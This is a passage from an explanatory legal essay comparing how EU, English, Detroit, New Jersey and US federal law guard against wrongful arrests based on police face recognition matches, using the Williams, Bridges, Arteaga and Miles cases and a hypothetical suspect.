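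EU law already demands more of human reviewers in the screening of airline passengers. Member states compare passengers' booking data with police databases and with fixed criteria for suspicious travel, and a person has to review every hit. In a 2022 judgment on this screening (case C-817/19), the Court of Justice noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had found at least five in six hits to be wrong.

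The court upheld the screening but limited it. Police may not use self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human control. One reason was that nobody may be able to work out why such a system flagged a particular passenger, which could leave the passenger without an effective way to challenge the result in court. The court also required authorities to give reviewers objective criteria for checking each hit, and to give the reviewer's conclusion precedence over the software's.

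A passenger wrongly flagged by the software therefore has more protection in EU law than Daniel, whose detective had no written criteria to follow. The judgment interprets a directive on passenger data, so it does not directly govern face searches, but its reasoning about opacity would fit any police system whose outputs nobody can explain.

In a British case, human review was not enough to make police face recognition lawful. South Wales Police used live face recognition to scan crowds, and Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued. The force pointed out that an officer always reviewed a match before anyone approached the person. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found the scanning unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over where to scan and whom to put on the watchlist.

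The court also held that the force had breached equality law by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Human review of each match did not satisfy its duty to check, and the judges observed that people misidentify faces too. The software's maker had refused, for commercial reasons, to share details of its training data. The court found this understandable but said it did not relieve the force of its duty.

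*Bridges* therefore pushes police towards testing a whole system, which Green wants agencies to do before they rely on human oversight. If Daniel lived in Cardiff, his lawyer could ask what tests the force had done. A good answer would make the software more credible in general, but it would not show that this match was right.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit rules

Robert Williams's arrest shows why a second piece of evidence needs to be independent of the match. In 2018 a thief took several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a picture from the shop's cameras through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. Detroit police then put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the shop's footage. She picked Williams. In January 2020, officers arrested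 him outside his home in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

Williams sued in 2021, alleging that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application (ACLU, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). Detroit paid him $300,000 (ABC News, *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*). The city did not admit liability, but it agreed to new rules (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice*, 2024), several of which would have stopped the investigation of Williams.

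| What happened to Williams | Detroit's rule since 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Police searched for a shoplifter's face | They may search only when investigating specified violent crimes or first-degree home invasion |
| The match led to a photo line-up | A supervisor must first confirm that independent, reliable evidence points to the suspect |
| A contractor who had seen only the footage picked him | The witness must have seen the suspect in person |
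| Police relied on the match and the line-up | An arrest or warrant request needs additional independent, reliable evidence |

Detroit's earlier policy was weaker. Police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that it required three sign-offs, and Metro Times reports that it also banned arrests based only on a match. Police still made wrongful arrests under that policy. They arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 after a robbery victim picked her from a line-up that followed a match, so the match was no longer the only evidence against her.

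Under the new rules, two examiners and a supervisor must approve a match before a detective receives it. Two commanding officers must then agree in writing before any arrest or warrant request. The detective has to attach a report on the match to a warrant request, so the judge can see the original image, any edits to it, and anything about it that makes the match less reliable. The report includes a warning that every result is false if the culprit has no photograph in the database.

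The form also lists when police took the matched photograph and how many other photographs of the same person are in the database. A reviewer can then ask why the software found one photograph and missed the rest. If Daniel has five photographs on file and only the oldest matches, the match is less convincing than if all five do.

In Detroit, Daniel's detective could not have held the line-up based on the match alone. The detective would first have had to look for other evidence, such as phone location records, which would have placed Daniel at the wedding.

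But the settlement binds only Detroit, and only Williams and the city can ask the court to enforce it, which the court can do until June 2028. Detroit must keep its record of searches for at least one year, which may be too short because some wrongful arrests take much longer to be discovered. The city also agreed to check arrests and warrants that followed matches between 2017 and 2023. If police find one without independent evidence, they must tell the prosecutor. The ACLU (2024) notes that prosecutors may then tell defence lawyers, but the agreement doesn't require police to contact the person they arrested.

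### What counts as independent evidence?

Other laws set weaker or less precise requirements. Article 26 of the AI Act will bar European police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a match from recorded images. Washington State already forbids police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Daniel's line-up might satisfy both rules, as Woodruff's line-up satisfied Detroit's old rule.

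Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, requires police to support a match with additional evidence obtained independently, and generally keeps the match out of criminal trials. A Maryland judge would have to decide whether the pharmacist's identification was independent, because the pharmacist had seen the robber, but the software had selected Daniel because he looked like the robber.

Virginia bars police from using a match in a sworn statement to establish probable cause, but lets a defendant use one as evidence of innocence. Letting defendants use matches is valuable because a search that points to somebody else could clear a suspect. But the bar on police may backfire. A judge who reads only that the pharmacist picked Daniel from a line-up might find the identification convincing, because the statement leaves out the match that would give the judge reason to doubt it. Detroit's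 rule is better on this point because police must show the judge the match but can't rely on it.

### When the suspect finds out

Even a strict evidence rule is hard to enforce if the suspect never learns about the match. New Jersey's courts have addressed this problem in two cases. Police charged Francisco Arteaga with the armed robbery of a phone shop in 2019 after software matched his police photograph to grainy footage. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that Arteaga, who lived in New York, said he had never been to New Jersey. An appeals court ruled, in an opinion by Mawla (2023), that prosecutors had to give him information about the search. He had asked for 13 items, including error rates, the full list of candidates, edited versions of the picture, the examiner's qualifications and the software's source code.

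The state's Supreme Court narrowed that ruling in June 2026. *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026) concerns a fatal 2021 shooting in Jersey City. An informant watched footage recorded about two blocks away and gave police the Instagram account of a man called "Fat Daddy". Police searched with his profile picture and got Miles's name. Relatives and acquaintances later recognised people in other footage, but nobody identified Miles as the gunman.

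Miles asked for the same 13 items. The court held that prosecutors must identify the tools they used and explain how they used them, and that defendants in most face recognition cases need at least this much for a fair trial. But a defendant who wants source code or other trade secrets must show a "particularized need" if the state has good reason to keep them secret. In *Arteaga*, an expert had explained why the defence needed the material, whereas Miles's lawyer told the court he didn't know how helpful the source code would be.

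This distinction is sensible because the candidate list could help Miles more than the code. One search had ranked him only eighth out of ten, so his lawyer could use the list to ask why police pursued him and not someone ranked higher. Miles could also challenge the search even though prosecutors did not plan to mention it at trial.

The disclosure was late and incomplete. By the time of the ruling, five years after the shooting, the defence had received four pages of search results and a letter from the state police saying they had no record of any request related to the case. The public defender's office told the court that it was "very unclear" where the results had come from. If Daniel lived in New Jersey, his lawyer could also demand the details of his match, but if nobody had kept a record of the search, a judge couldn't order the police to hand it over.

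Article 86 of the AI Act gives people in the EU the right to ask for a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly harms them. The article is outside the postponed chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But that chapter contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so police could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. Other EU or national laws can also restrict the right.

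### Can an officer vouch for software in court?

American prosecutors who want to show a jury an AI output may be able to avoid the usual test for scientific evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to rest on reliable methods. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, points out that this rule doesn't clearly cover a face match if the witness "merely 'pressed the button'" and doesn't know how the software works. According to the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, cited in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

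The committee that Furman chairs proposed Rule 707 to fill this gap. The latest draft would apply the reliability standards for experts to AI outputs that a party presents without an expert. It would also require advance notice and usually an expert to explain the system, though strong validation studies might be enough in exceptional cases. Judges would consider whether someone independent of the developer had tested the system, and whether the test conditions resembled those of the case before them. In considering the test conditions, they would notice if a vendor had cited results from clear photographs to support a match from a blurred one.

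The draft was not law in December 2026. In May, the committee decided not to release the revised version for public comment, and asked experts for advice first. At a hearing in October, it struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported in November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin proposes a solution based on the rule against hearsay, but the committee thought that rule probably didn't apply, because nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

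Rule 707 would do little for Daniel in any case. It governs trials, and federal evidence rules mostly don't apply when police ask for a warrant or prosecutors go to a grand jury. Prosecutors could also leave the match out at trial and call the pharmacist to testify instead.

### Who could free Daniel?

| Where Daniel lives | What police need before the arrest | Who learns of the match | Who can undo the arrest |
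| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, December 2026 | Whatever national law requires, with a person taking part | Daniel or his lawyer, if the match is essential to challenging his detention | A court |
| EU, from December 2027 | Two people confirm the match, unless police are exempt, and it is not the sole basis | As above, and data protection and AI regulators can ask for the record | A court |
| England | Reasonable grounds for suspicion | His lawyer, if the match could help the defence | A custody officer, prosecutor or court |
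| Detroit | Independent evidence and approval from two commanders | The prosecutor and, if police seek a warrant, the judge | A prosecutor or judge |
| New Jersey | Probable cause | His lawyer, after he is charged | A prosecutor or judge |

In England, Daniel's case gets an early check from a custody officer who isn't part of the investigation. The officer decides whether there is enough evidence to charge him and, if not, whether police have grounds to keep holding him. If Daniel mentions the wedding, the officer can ask the detective to call the venue. But custody officers aren't required to know anything about face recognition, and one might treat the line-up as independent confirmation of the match.

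In the United States, a judge must usually review the evidence within 48 hours if police arrest someone without a warrant. With a warrant, a judge has already approved the arrest, and a new review of the evidence may come much later. In both cases the judge depends largely on what police choose to reveal. Detroit's attached report therefore matters most at this stage, before Daniel can collect his own evidence.

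### Stops that never reach a court

Most of these protections apply only once someone is arrested or charged with a crime. Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, welcomes the *Miles* judgment but asks "What About the Rest of Us?" The ruling is based on a defendant's right to a fair trial. If police use a match to question Daniel at work and then lose interest in him, his employer may remember the visit, but he has no trial at which to demand the candidate list.

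Traffic stops are even harder to challenge. Laperruque describes a 404 Media report that teams at the Department of Homeland Security flag people for stops and searches based on their "financial activity patterns". If officers search a driver and let her go, she could sue, but she would first have to learn that her spending had prompted the stop. Detroit's settlement would not help her because it covers only face recognition.

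American deportation proceedings are civil, so a person whom immigration officers detain after a scan with Mobile Fortify can't rely on the disclosure rights of a criminal defendant. In New Jersey, a murder defendant has a clearer legal right to information about a face search than a citizen whom immigration officers detain by mistake.
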